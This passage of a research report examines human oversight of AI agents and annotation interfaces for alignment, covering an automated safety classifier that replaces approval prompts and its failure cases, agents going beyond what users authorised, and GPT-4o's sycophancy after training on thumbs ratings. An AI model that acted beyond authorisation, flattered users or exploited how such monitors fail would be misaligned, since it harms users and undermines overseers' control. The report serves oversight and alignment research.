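In all these studies, one person supervised a few tasks at most. In ordinary use, people already give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's longest runs without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. According to jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of that research, experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of cases compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once this way, but returns to manual review for work that affects other teams.

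Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one internal platform. People become unable to monitor agents' work well before it reaches that scale. Suppose each agent takes an action every 30 seconds and a person needs 8 seconds to answer an approval prompt. The agents would take 1,000 actions a second, and approving them all would require 8,000 people working without a break. Eight people could keep up if software referred one action in 1,000 to them.

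Automated monitoring therefore has to take over the work of noticing problems and stopping them in time. One example is the classifier that Anthropic built to replace permission prompts in Claude Code. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

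In tests described by Anthropic, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At 1,000 actions a second, that would be four false alarms a second, enough to occupy 32 people if a person reviewed each one. The retries make this manageable.

The misses are more serious. In a set of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, the classifier allowed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

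People can still make some decisions at this scale. One standing rule that allows or forbids an action outright can cover any number of agents, as long as software enforces it. People can also approve plans for the few tasks with serious consequences, and individual actions that are both rare and hard to undo. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

People also need to review a random sample of what the monitor allowed, since they can't learn what it missed from the actions it flagged. Suppose 1% of agents' runs contain a serious error and reviewers catch 54% of errors, as they did with both of Magentic-UI's displays. They would need to read about 550 records for a 95% chance of catching at least one error. At just under four minutes each, this would take one person about 36 hours, or a working week. By then, it would be too late to recover deleted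 files or retract published messages.

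## Testing whether a better interface gives a better-aligned model

An interface study usually ends once people have given their judgments. To claim that the interface makes an AI system better aligned, researchers need to follow those judgments through training:

interface → judgments → reward model → trained model → behaviour in use

The effect of a better interface can disappear at any step between the interface and the assistant's behaviour. People may not judge answers any better with the new interface. If it removes only random errors from their judgments, a developer with plenty of labels may get almost the same reward model. A better reward model may not produce a better assistant, because training pushes the assistant towards answers unlike any the annotators saw, where the reward model's predictions are least reliable. And an assistant that does well on test questions may still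 behave badly with people who ask about other things or follow its advice for months.

Researchers can test whether an interface gives better-behaved models without measuring the steps in between. If they assign annotators to interfaces at random, train several models on each interface's labels, and find that one interface consistently gives better-behaved models, the interface must be the cause. Measuring the steps in between helps explain why it worked, and so whether it would work on another task.

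Two more studies go beyond people's judgments. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) trained models on four kinds of feedback from professional designers. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell that an update has made an agent worse. The table shows what the main studies measured at each step.

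| Study | Judgments | Reward model | Trained system | Behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DxHF* | Agreement with existing labels | – | – | – |
| Jain and colleagues | Accuracy against trusted labels | – | – | – |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Fit to the intended standard | Fitted to each group's choices | Driving in a grid game | – |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Errors against a known reward | Trained during each session | Simulated robot, scored on the known reward | – |
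| Wu and colleagues | Agreement with six researchers | One for each kind of feedback | Generated screens, judged by the same researchers | – |
| Solomon and colleagues | – | – | Chosen from six ready-made agents | Whether people accepted updates and relied on the agent |

### Learning from designers

Wu and colleagues, who work at Apple, wanted to improve models that write the code for an app screen from a short description. They recruited 21 designers with between 2 and more than 30 years' experience. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes with each of four interfaces, in random order:

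- Ranking: choose the better designed of two screens.
- Commenting: write a list of criticisms of one screen.
- Sketching: draw boxes or points on a screen and attach a comment to each.
- Revising: edit the screen in ordinary design software.

The designers estimated that they spent 33% of their normal working time on tasks like revising and only 9% on tasks like ranking.

Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, generated 32 screens for each description. An automatic scoring model called UIClip kept the best eight, so the designers saw few obviously bad ones.

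The researchers then converted all the feedback into preference pairs. Ranking produces pairs directly. For revising, they labelled the designer's edited screen as preferred and the original as rejected. For commenting and sketching, Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote the screen's code to follow the designer's remarks, and the researchers labelled the rewritten screen as preferred. To check the labels, six members of the research team chose the better screen in each of a sample of pairs, without knowing which was labelled preferred.

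| Interface | Screens or pairs annotated | Researchers' agreement with the label | Model trained on this feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of the six tested |
| Commenting | 152 | 57.3% | No improvement |
| Sketching | 181 | 63.6% | Best of the six tested |
| Revising | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the original model |

For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model that takes a description and a picture of a screen and gives a score. The loss for one pair is

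max(0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻))

where s⁺ is the score of the preferred screen, s⁻ is the score of the rejected one and m is 0.01. The loss reaches zero once the preferred screen leads by at least m. (The formula printed in the paper has the two scores the wrong way round, which would reward the model for preferring the rejected screen.) The researchers started from UIClip and adjusted only its last layer. They also mixed in pairs that UIClip had labelled itself, so that the reward model would see some bad screens too.

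Next, they had the generator write about 400,000 screens from 11,600 new descriptions, and the reward model scored them. For each description, the highest-scoring screen became the preferred example and a randomly chosen one the rejected example. The researchers fine-tuned the generator on these pairs with ORPO, a method that makes preferred outputs more likely relative to rejected ones. The designers' feedback therefore reached the generator only through the reward model.

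The same six researchers judged the results in 405 blind comparisons between screens from six models: the original, one trained with UIClip alone, and one trained with each kind of designer feedback. The sketch-trained model ranked highest, and even the model trained with UIClip alone improved on the original.

Designers spent the same amount of time on each interface, so the results can help a developer with a fixed budget choose between them. Ranking produced almost 17 times as many annotations as revising but still gave the worst model, so labels per hour would have been a poor basis for that choice. Wu and colleagues suggest that revisions contain less noise because two designers can fix the same fault in different ways without contradicting each other. A revision can also show the model a design that it would rarely produce itself, whereas designers who rank can only choose among designs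 the model has already produced. Sketching may have beaten revising because it gave nearly three times as many examples. Comments from the sketching interface were also specific, such as requests for larger text, while those from the commenting interface were often too general for Qwen2.5-Coder to act on.

The researchers also used the sketch-based reward model to train two other generators, and both improved. After this training, one of them, Qwen3-Coder, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 in the judges' comparisons, although the reward model had learned from only 181 annotated screens. But Qwen3-Coder had already beaten the sketch-trained version of the older model before this training, so switching to a newer base model helped more than changing the feedback.

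The comparison has some weaknesses. The 405 judgments cover 15 pairings of models, or about 27 each, and a model would have to win 20 of 27 for the difference within a pair to be statistically significant. The researchers describe only one trained generator for each kind of feedback, so part of the ranking could be due to chance in training. Sketching and ranking also differ in much more than the interface, since a language model rewrote the sketched pages. Adding a condition in which the language model improved pages without any designer's feedback would show how much of the gain came from the rewriting. Rewriting alone probably isn't enough to produce the gain, because the same model rewrote pages for the commenting condition and the resulting generator did not improve.

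Nobody tried to use the generated screens either. A judge looking at a picture can see that the text is too small, but not that users can't work out how to get back from the payment page.

### Other studies that retrain a model

The other retraining studies, including the one with the delivery game, mostly take place in simulations, where researchers know the true reward. For robots, Kompatscher and colleagues report an average true reward of 1,043 when people compared groups, 61% higher than the 648 when they compared pairs. The study had only ten participants, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance.

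*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) uses an annotation interface that shows two language-model answers to a query, both drawing on the same source document. Annotators highlight passages in each, give reasons for the highlights and then choose the better answer.

Such an interface could help by giving the training algorithm more information, and highlighting may also make people choose more carefully. To separate these effects, researchers could train one model on the highlights and choices, another on only the choices made after highlighting, and a third on choices from people who never highlighted anything. The difference between the last two models would reflect the interface's effect on judgment. Similarly, the designers may have judged no better when they sketched, but sketching gave them a way to show what was wrong.

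### Who decides what is correct

Unlike simulated robot tasks, chat answers usually have no true reward. The accuracy figures for DxHF (66.3%) and plain text (61.6%) measure agreement with labels from the HH-RLHF dataset, which Anthropic collected by showing crowdworkers two answers side by side. The labels used to judge DxHF therefore came from an interface much like the plain-text one it was compared with.

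A better interface can score worse against the old labels if they contain mistakes that plain text encourages. In an invented example, 20 of 100 labels are wrong because the original annotators overlooked a false claim.

| | Plain text | Better interface |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that match one of the 80 correct labels | 64 | 68 |
| Choices that match one of the 20 wrong labels | 14 | 6 |
| Agreement with the labels | 78% | 74% |
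| True accuracy | 70% | 82% |

People who use plain text tend to repeat the original mistakes, and each repeated mistake counts as a correct answer. People who use the better interface are 12 points more accurate but appear 4 points less accurate.

Label errors could also make DxHF's advantage look smaller than it is. If 20% of the labels were wrong for reasons unrelated to what the new participants did, true accuracies of about 69% and 77% would produce the observed 61.6% and 66.3%. DxHF's real advantage would then be about 8 points instead of 4.7. Nobody can say which correction applies without knowing what kinds of mistakes the labels contain.

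The DxHF study found that the interface made people's choices vary less and moved them towards the consensus. The researchers count this as an advantage because it reduces the effect of rushed judgments, but they warn that the language model behind the display could introduce its own bias, which would also make people agree more. They removed pairs of answers whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, to limit the influence of a preference for long answers. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it means that the study can't show whether DxHF reduces that preference.

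The designer study has a similar problem. The six judges agreed with the designers' rankings only about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. Even a model that had learned the designers' taste perfectly from those rankings might therefore have lost with these judges. Designers who had not taken part would have been a fairer panel.

### How many judgments a comparison needs

Even with a perfect answer key, a study needs enough judgments to distinguish 61.6% from 66.3%. The arithmetic here is this report's own and does not appear in the *DxHF* paper. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent labels per interface is

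n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.616 and p₂ = 0.663, this gives 7.84 × 0.460 / 0.047², or about 1,630.

In the DxHF study, 160 people each judged five pairs with each interface, which gave 800 labels per interface. If those labels were independent, the study would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.7 points. The researchers found a significant difference, but significant results from studies with low power tend to overstate the effect. Detecting a true difference of 3 points would take about 4,060 labels per interface.

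The 800 labels are not independent, however, because each person used both interfaces. As in any within-subjects design, this pairing reduces the number of labels needed. If any two judgments by the same person have correlation c, the required number is multiplied by 1 − c. With c at 0.1, it falls from 1,630 labels per interface to about 1,470, which would take 293 people making five judgments with each interface, still far more than 160.

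Because the study reuses the same ten pairs of answers, adding participants makes the estimate for those pairs more precise but doesn't show how DxHF would perform on others. Suppose DxHF's advantage varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten pairs, the choice of pairs alone adds a standard error of 10/√10, or 3.2 points, no matter how many people take part. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.7-point average advantage, the study would need a total standard error of about 1.7 points, which requires at least 36 pairs even with unlimited participants. With 200 pairs, it would need about 2,000 independent labels per interface.

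How researchers divide the pairs between the interfaces can also bias the comparison. If the same five pairs always appeared in DxHF and happened to be easier, DxHF would seem better than it is. Assigning the pairs at random for each participant avoids this.

### When users approve of the wrong behaviour

A developer could ask users whether they are satisfied instead of looking for a correct answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

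The update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66 if thumbs ratings have a weight of 20%, but the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70 if the weight is 50%. The order reverses at a weight of about 43%, although the ratings of both answers stay the same.

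OpenAI's tests before release did not prevent the problem. Results from its standard evaluations looked good, as did those from a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it. The company has since called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when test results look good.

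This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem after release. But the episode shows why satisfaction is a poor measure of alignment. Users in the trial were satisfied because of the fault, so a larger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely. The ratings also record a reaction to the answer before the user has seen its consequences. Someone encouraged to resign in anger may press thumbs-up that evening and regret resigning a month later, but the rating would not capture that regret. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

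### Whether people notice a harmful update

People also find it hard to judge a change in a system by watching it. Solomon and colleagues had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software replaced the agent with whichever ready-made alternative best matched the corrections so far. With no one to reject bad updates, 74% of updates improved the agent's average score on the board where the person had given the corrections, but only 65% improved it across 18 boards.

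Most participants could compare the old and new agents side by side and reject the update. Some saw both agents on the board they had just corrected, and others saw them on the board where the agents' scores differed most. When an update made the agent worse overall, the first group chose correctly 42.0% of the time and the second 72.7%. The groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations they saw (average ratings of 4.98 and 4.90), so a designer who relied on satisfaction would have had no reason to choose the more useful demonstration.

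The contrasting board is hard to copy outside a game, because the researchers used the true scores to find it. A developer who could calculate the true scores for a chat assistant wouldn't need to ask users whether it had improved. A developer without them could choose the questions on which the two versions' answers differ most, but large differences in wording may have little to do with quality.

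### Claims about people without tests on people

Research on explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable, has a longer history of making untested claims about people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject. They read the 253 that contained terms suggesting tests with people, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported such a test.

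The true proportion is almost certainly higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and its terms included "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", the usual name for this kind of research. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five involved users, nearly 30 times their own estimate.

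Their closer reading of the smaller set is more informative. After they removed 16 irrelevant papers, 109 of the remaining 237 (46%) had not tested their method on people, despite using terms that suggested they had. Some only compared the system's output with labels people had written earlier. Of the papers that did run tests, 13 didn't report the number of participants. Many of the tests simply asked people whether something was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

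Interface research for alignment often has the opposite gap. The DxHF team carefully tested its interface on people but did not train a model on their answers. In both fields, the claim in the title depends on a step the researchers left out.

### A protocol for the whole chain

A study could cover every step for DxHF and plain text as follows. The numbers are rough planning figures.

1. **Build an independent answer key.** Experts with reference works and no time limit choose the better answer in 200 pairs. Researchers plant errors in another 1,000 good answers, which is cheaper. In many pairs, the worse answer should be longer or more flattering, since these are mistakes that plain text may encourage.

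2. **Collect labels at equal cost.** Researchers randomly assign 200 annotators to each interface, for three half-hour sessions spread over several weeks so that the effects of practice can appear. At the £6 per half-hour that the DxHF participants received, this costs £3,600 per interface. If a judgment takes 60 seconds with plain text and 78 with DxHF, each person makes about 90 or 69 judgments. Twenty of these are test pairs from the experts' set, mixed in without notice. That gives 4,000 test judgments per interface, worth about 2,050 independent ones if judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05.

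3. **Train the reward models.** The other judgments provide about 14,000 labels from plain text and 9,800 from DxHF. Researchers train one set of reward models on all the labels, to find out which interface is the better use of money, and another on 9,800 from each, to find out which gives better labels. Everything else in the training stays the same, with five runs for each dataset. The 1,000 pairs with planted errors then show which mistakes each reward model has learned.

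4. **Train the assistants.** Each reward model trains one assistant from the same starting point. Researchers save several versions along the way, in case the later ones get worse. They also train assistants on labels from an AI judge alone, to check that the annotators are worth paying.

5. **Test the assistants in use.** New participants each use one assistant through an ordinary chat window, without knowing how it was trained. They do tasks with results that researchers can check, such as finding the cheapest phone contract that meets five requirements. Some start with a mistaken belief, so that the assistant has an opportunity to flatter them. Researchers record the results and the false claims people accept, and ask a week later whether people stand by their decisions. They ask about satisfaction too, but don't use it to choose the winner.

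6. **Compare training runs as well as users.** Two assistants trained on the same labels will differ somewhat by chance. If their success rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from run to run, five runs per interface can reliably detect a difference of only about 4 points, however many people try them. Researchers should decide on the main measure and the number of runs before they collect any labels.

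A developer could use the results at each step to decide what to do next. If DxHF gave better reward models from equal numbers of labels but not from equal spending, the developer should buy more plain-text labels. If the reward models improved but the assistants didn't, the developer should look at the training method before redesigning the screen again. If the assistants made people more satisfied but less successful at the phone-contract task, the developer should not release them.

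## How the two research communities are connected

A study of how an annotation interface affects the trained assistant needs people who can run a careful user study and people who can train many models. These two groups mostly work in different places. HCI researchers publish mainly at their own conferences, the best known of which is the ACM Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems (CHI). Alignment researchers publish at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, and AI companies often publish results directly on their own websites.

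### People inside the AI companies

OpenAI's 2019 plan to hire social scientists, announced with Irving and Askell's paper, was an early attempt to bring the two communities into one organisation. It is hard to tell how many it hired or which later experiments they ran. Askell moved to Anthropic, where she co-wrote *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which describes a chat assistant meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. The paper credits Askell with the first mock-up of the interface where people talked to the assistant and chose between its answers. She also recruited and trained the workers who used it, and ran the first experiments comparing models. Irving later joined the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which now funds outside research on alignment.

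AI companies have since run many experiments with human participants, including OpenAI's on critiques, Anthropic's on dangerous commands, Google DeepMind's on evidence, and Apple's on feedback from designers.

### The bidirectional alignment meetings

Outside the companies, a group around Hua Shen and Tiffany Knearem, who also led the review of 411 papers, has done much of the organising. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) proposed a special interest group (a discussion session for people who share a topic) for CHI in April 2025. Its aims were to outline the emerging research, propose future goals and set up a shared platform for researchers from several fields.

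The two communities have a shared platform. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* reports that the CHI session drew over 100 people and filled the room, that a related ICLR workshop that year received more than 100 submissions, and that the group's online chat channel has over 250 members. The closest thing to a blueprint is *Position* (2025), a NeurIPS paper that uses the group's review to argue for the two-way view of alignment. The paper brought that argument to a machine-learning audience, and Terry, who led the work on the three gulfs, is a co-author. But the review was public before the CHI session, so it can't be credited to the session.

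The BiAlign workshop in Barcelona in April 2026 was planned as a three-hour meeting for 30 to 50 people, with 35 minutes for groups to map problems and possible solutions and 30 minutes to draft short papers. The organisers promised a report, recordings and published proceedings, and hoped that some drafts would grow into full papers. It isn't yet clear how much of this has appeared. The plans did not include a joint experiment or a shared dataset. Participants could outline a study in the half hour for drafting, but they would not have time to agree on who would train the models.

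Four of the workshop's 11 organisers had also organised the 2025 session, and four work at Google, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. ConstitutionMaker and Morae each have a lead author who worked on the group's earlier review. The same few people therefore account for many of the links between the fields. Interest at the conference extends beyond this group, though, as the CHI 2026 programme also had workshops on human expertise in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave) and on collaboration between people and agents.

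The organisers say the HCI community's voice has been "notably absent" from alignment workshops at machine-learning conferences. They name three such workshops from 2024 but don't count how many papers or speakers came from HCI.

### Measuring the separation

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics research. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They classified papers with only safety terms as safety, those with only ethics terms as ethics, and the 9.5% with both as mixed. They classified each author the same way, by adding up the terms in that author's papers.

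They then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out authors with only one paper. Among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1% of collaborations joined two people on the same side. If people chose collaborators without regard to side, the figure would be about 50%.

This sounds like a deep split, but 51% of these authors were mixed, and the 83.1% seems to ignore them. The study also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. So for every 1,000 collaborations within safety, about 361 led outside it. If all 361 led to ethics researchers, they would be the other 31.8% of the ethics researchers' collaborations, which means about 773 took place within ethics. The share on the same side would then be

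(1,000 + 773) / (1,000 + 773 + 361) = 83.1%

This matches the reported figure without counting any collaborations as involving mixed authors, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left the 2,328 mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Mixed authors are the most likely to connect the two fields, so the figure probably makes the fields look more divided than they are.

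Other measures are easier to interpret because Roytburg and Miller also calculated them after shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. The results with shuffled labels show what to expect from a network of the same shape in which the labels are unrelated to who is connected to whom.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the sides that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
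| Same, for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that a few authors connect the two fields. However, the network depends on a few authors almost as much when the labels are random, so this mostly reflects how co-authorship works in general. The last row is better evidence of separation, because about a fifth fewer pairs can reach each other than would be expected by chance.

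None of the twelve conferences is an HCI conference, so these numbers don't measure how far HCI is from alignment. No comparable study of those two fields seems to exist. Such a study could add CHI and similar conferences to the list and treat mixed authors as a separate group. It should count citations as well as co-authors, because an alignment researcher can use a study of annotation screens without working with the people who ran it.

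### What each field rewards

An HCI paper can consist of a new interface and a careful account of how a dozen people used it, while a machine-learning paper usually has to show that a method improves a model. A study of whether annotators comparing two answers read the second as carefully as the first could therefore seem too narrow to HCI reviewers and too far from a working model to machine-learning reviewers.

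The fields also count their samples differently. The EvalGen study had nine participants and the ConstitutionMaker study had 14. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports using about 40 contractors, who ranked answers to 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered at least four answers, so the contractors supplied at least 198,000 pairs, or about 5,000 each. That is plenty of data for training a reward model, but it comes from only about 40 people, and OpenAI selected them partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers. Collecting more pairs from the same contractors would not show what other people prefer.

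OpenAI had practical reasons for these choices. A small team working full-time is easier to talk to, and having only one person label most comparisons saved money. The paper acknowledges that the contractors do not represent everyone who will use the models, and that labelling examples several times could reveal where people disagree. If three people instead of one labelled 5% of the prompts, the labelling bill would rise by only 10%, and the developer could estimate how much of the data depends on who labelled it.

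Publication is slow compared with the release of new models. The review by Shen and colleagues covered papers up to January 2024, and the version for NeurIPS appeared in 2025. Many machine-learning authors avoid the delay by posting papers online while they wait for a decision. Delay harms some findings more than others. A measurement of how often one model invents bugs is out of date once a new model replaces it, but the finding that people check a recommendation less carefully after answering questions about it may last longer, because it is mainly about people.

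Lack of access to model training is probably the largest practical barrier. A university group can pay a few hundred people to compare two screens, but it usually can't retrain a leading model on their answers. AI companies can, but they have little reason to publish a result that helps competitors collect better data. HCI researchers therefore have an incentive to study people's judgments without training a model on them, as the DxHF study did.

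The fields also differ over which risks matter. Roytburg and Miller describe a dispute between safety and ethics in which one side complains that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from harms people already suffer. The other complains that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. HCI researchers can face both complaints. The Barcelona workshop invited papers on fairness, agency, equity and responsibility, whereas AISI asks how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security. Research on whether people notice a dangerous command could appeal to both audiences, but it would be harder to interest AISI in research on a chatbot's cultural assumptions.

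The disagreement has always been partial. Askell and colleagues answered the first complaint in 2021 by calling the evaluation of current models an essential safety project. They shared the concern that very capable systems will pose different problems, but thought aligning existing models was the best place to start.

### What the papers behind the assistant cite

One advocate of putting interface design first complains that the papers that introduced the AI assistant cite no research on interfaces, and that nobody seems to have considered an alternative to chat. The advocate treats Anthropic's 2021 paper as the founding description of the assistant, and includes the GPT-2 and InstructGPT papers in the complaint.

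It is right about the references in Anthropic's paper. None of the 48 is about interface design or comes from an HCI conference. Terry co-wrote one of them, but that paper is about how well language models write programs.

The researchers did think about the interface. They designed and built one, and published a picture of it with a description of how it worked. By default it showed two answers and asked the person to choose the more helpful and honest one. Askell also knew about HCI, since her 2019 paper with Irving borrowed a technique from it. Askell and colleagues argued for studying an assistant that accepts any written request because people could then probe it however they liked and find more of its faults. This is a good reason to use chat for testing, but it doesn't show that chat is the best way for people to use the finished product.

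The complaint is only half right about InstructGPT. The paper cites no work from HCI conferences, but it says that there are many ways to design the screen on which people give feedback, and calls this "an interesting human-computer interaction problem". Its appendix contains an example of the problem, in which the design of an early screen affected whose requests the model learned from. The screen asked contractors to write a general instruction and several worked examples of it, and OpenAI turned each submission into several training examples. Largely for this reason, the first stage of training used 11,295 prompts from contractors and only 1,430 from customers.

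The absence of such references from the GPT-2 paper means very little, because GPT-2 was a base model, not an assistant. The idea of an assistant also appeared outside safety research. The InstructGPT paper lists invented but realistic examples of what customers typed into GPT-3, and one of them begins by describing an AI assistant that is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly".

The remaining valid complaint is that these researchers identified a design problem and left it for someone else to solve. Comparing chat with another format, on tasks where researchers could check the results, would have been more useful than adding HCI references, which wouldn't have solved the problem.

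### Funding for joint work

The clearest recent source of money is AISI's Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first grants and puts total funding at £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project if all of it went to those 60. AISI says the grants awarded in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

The Alignment Project is open to people who study human judgment. The UK government invited researchers in disciplines "from computer sciences to cognitive science", and My Research Connect's listing for applicants, *AISI Alignment Project*, includes cognitive science among the research areas. Many of the alignment questions in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* concern scalable oversight and debate, the methods for which Irving and Askell wanted experiments on people. The project also welcomes proposals on problems it doesn't list.

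Interface researchers would still have to explain how their work fits AISI's research goals. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. A study of approval prompts fits the first goal, but a study of annotation screens fits the second only if it shows that better judgments from annotators change a model's behavior, which requires the applicant to train models. AISI expected to reopen applications in summer 2026.

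The computing support may therefore matter more to HCI researchers than the cash. Paying annotators £3,600 for each of two interfaces, as in the protocol for comparing DxHF with plain text, would use about a seventh of the smallest grant. The same protocol also needs at least 15 reward models and as many assistants. The project offers cloud computing, with up to £5 million of credits from Amazon's cloud business across the programme, and credits for using companies' models over the internet. The model credits let researchers query a leading model but usually don't let them retrain it in the way an experiment requires, so most applicants would have to train an open model instead.
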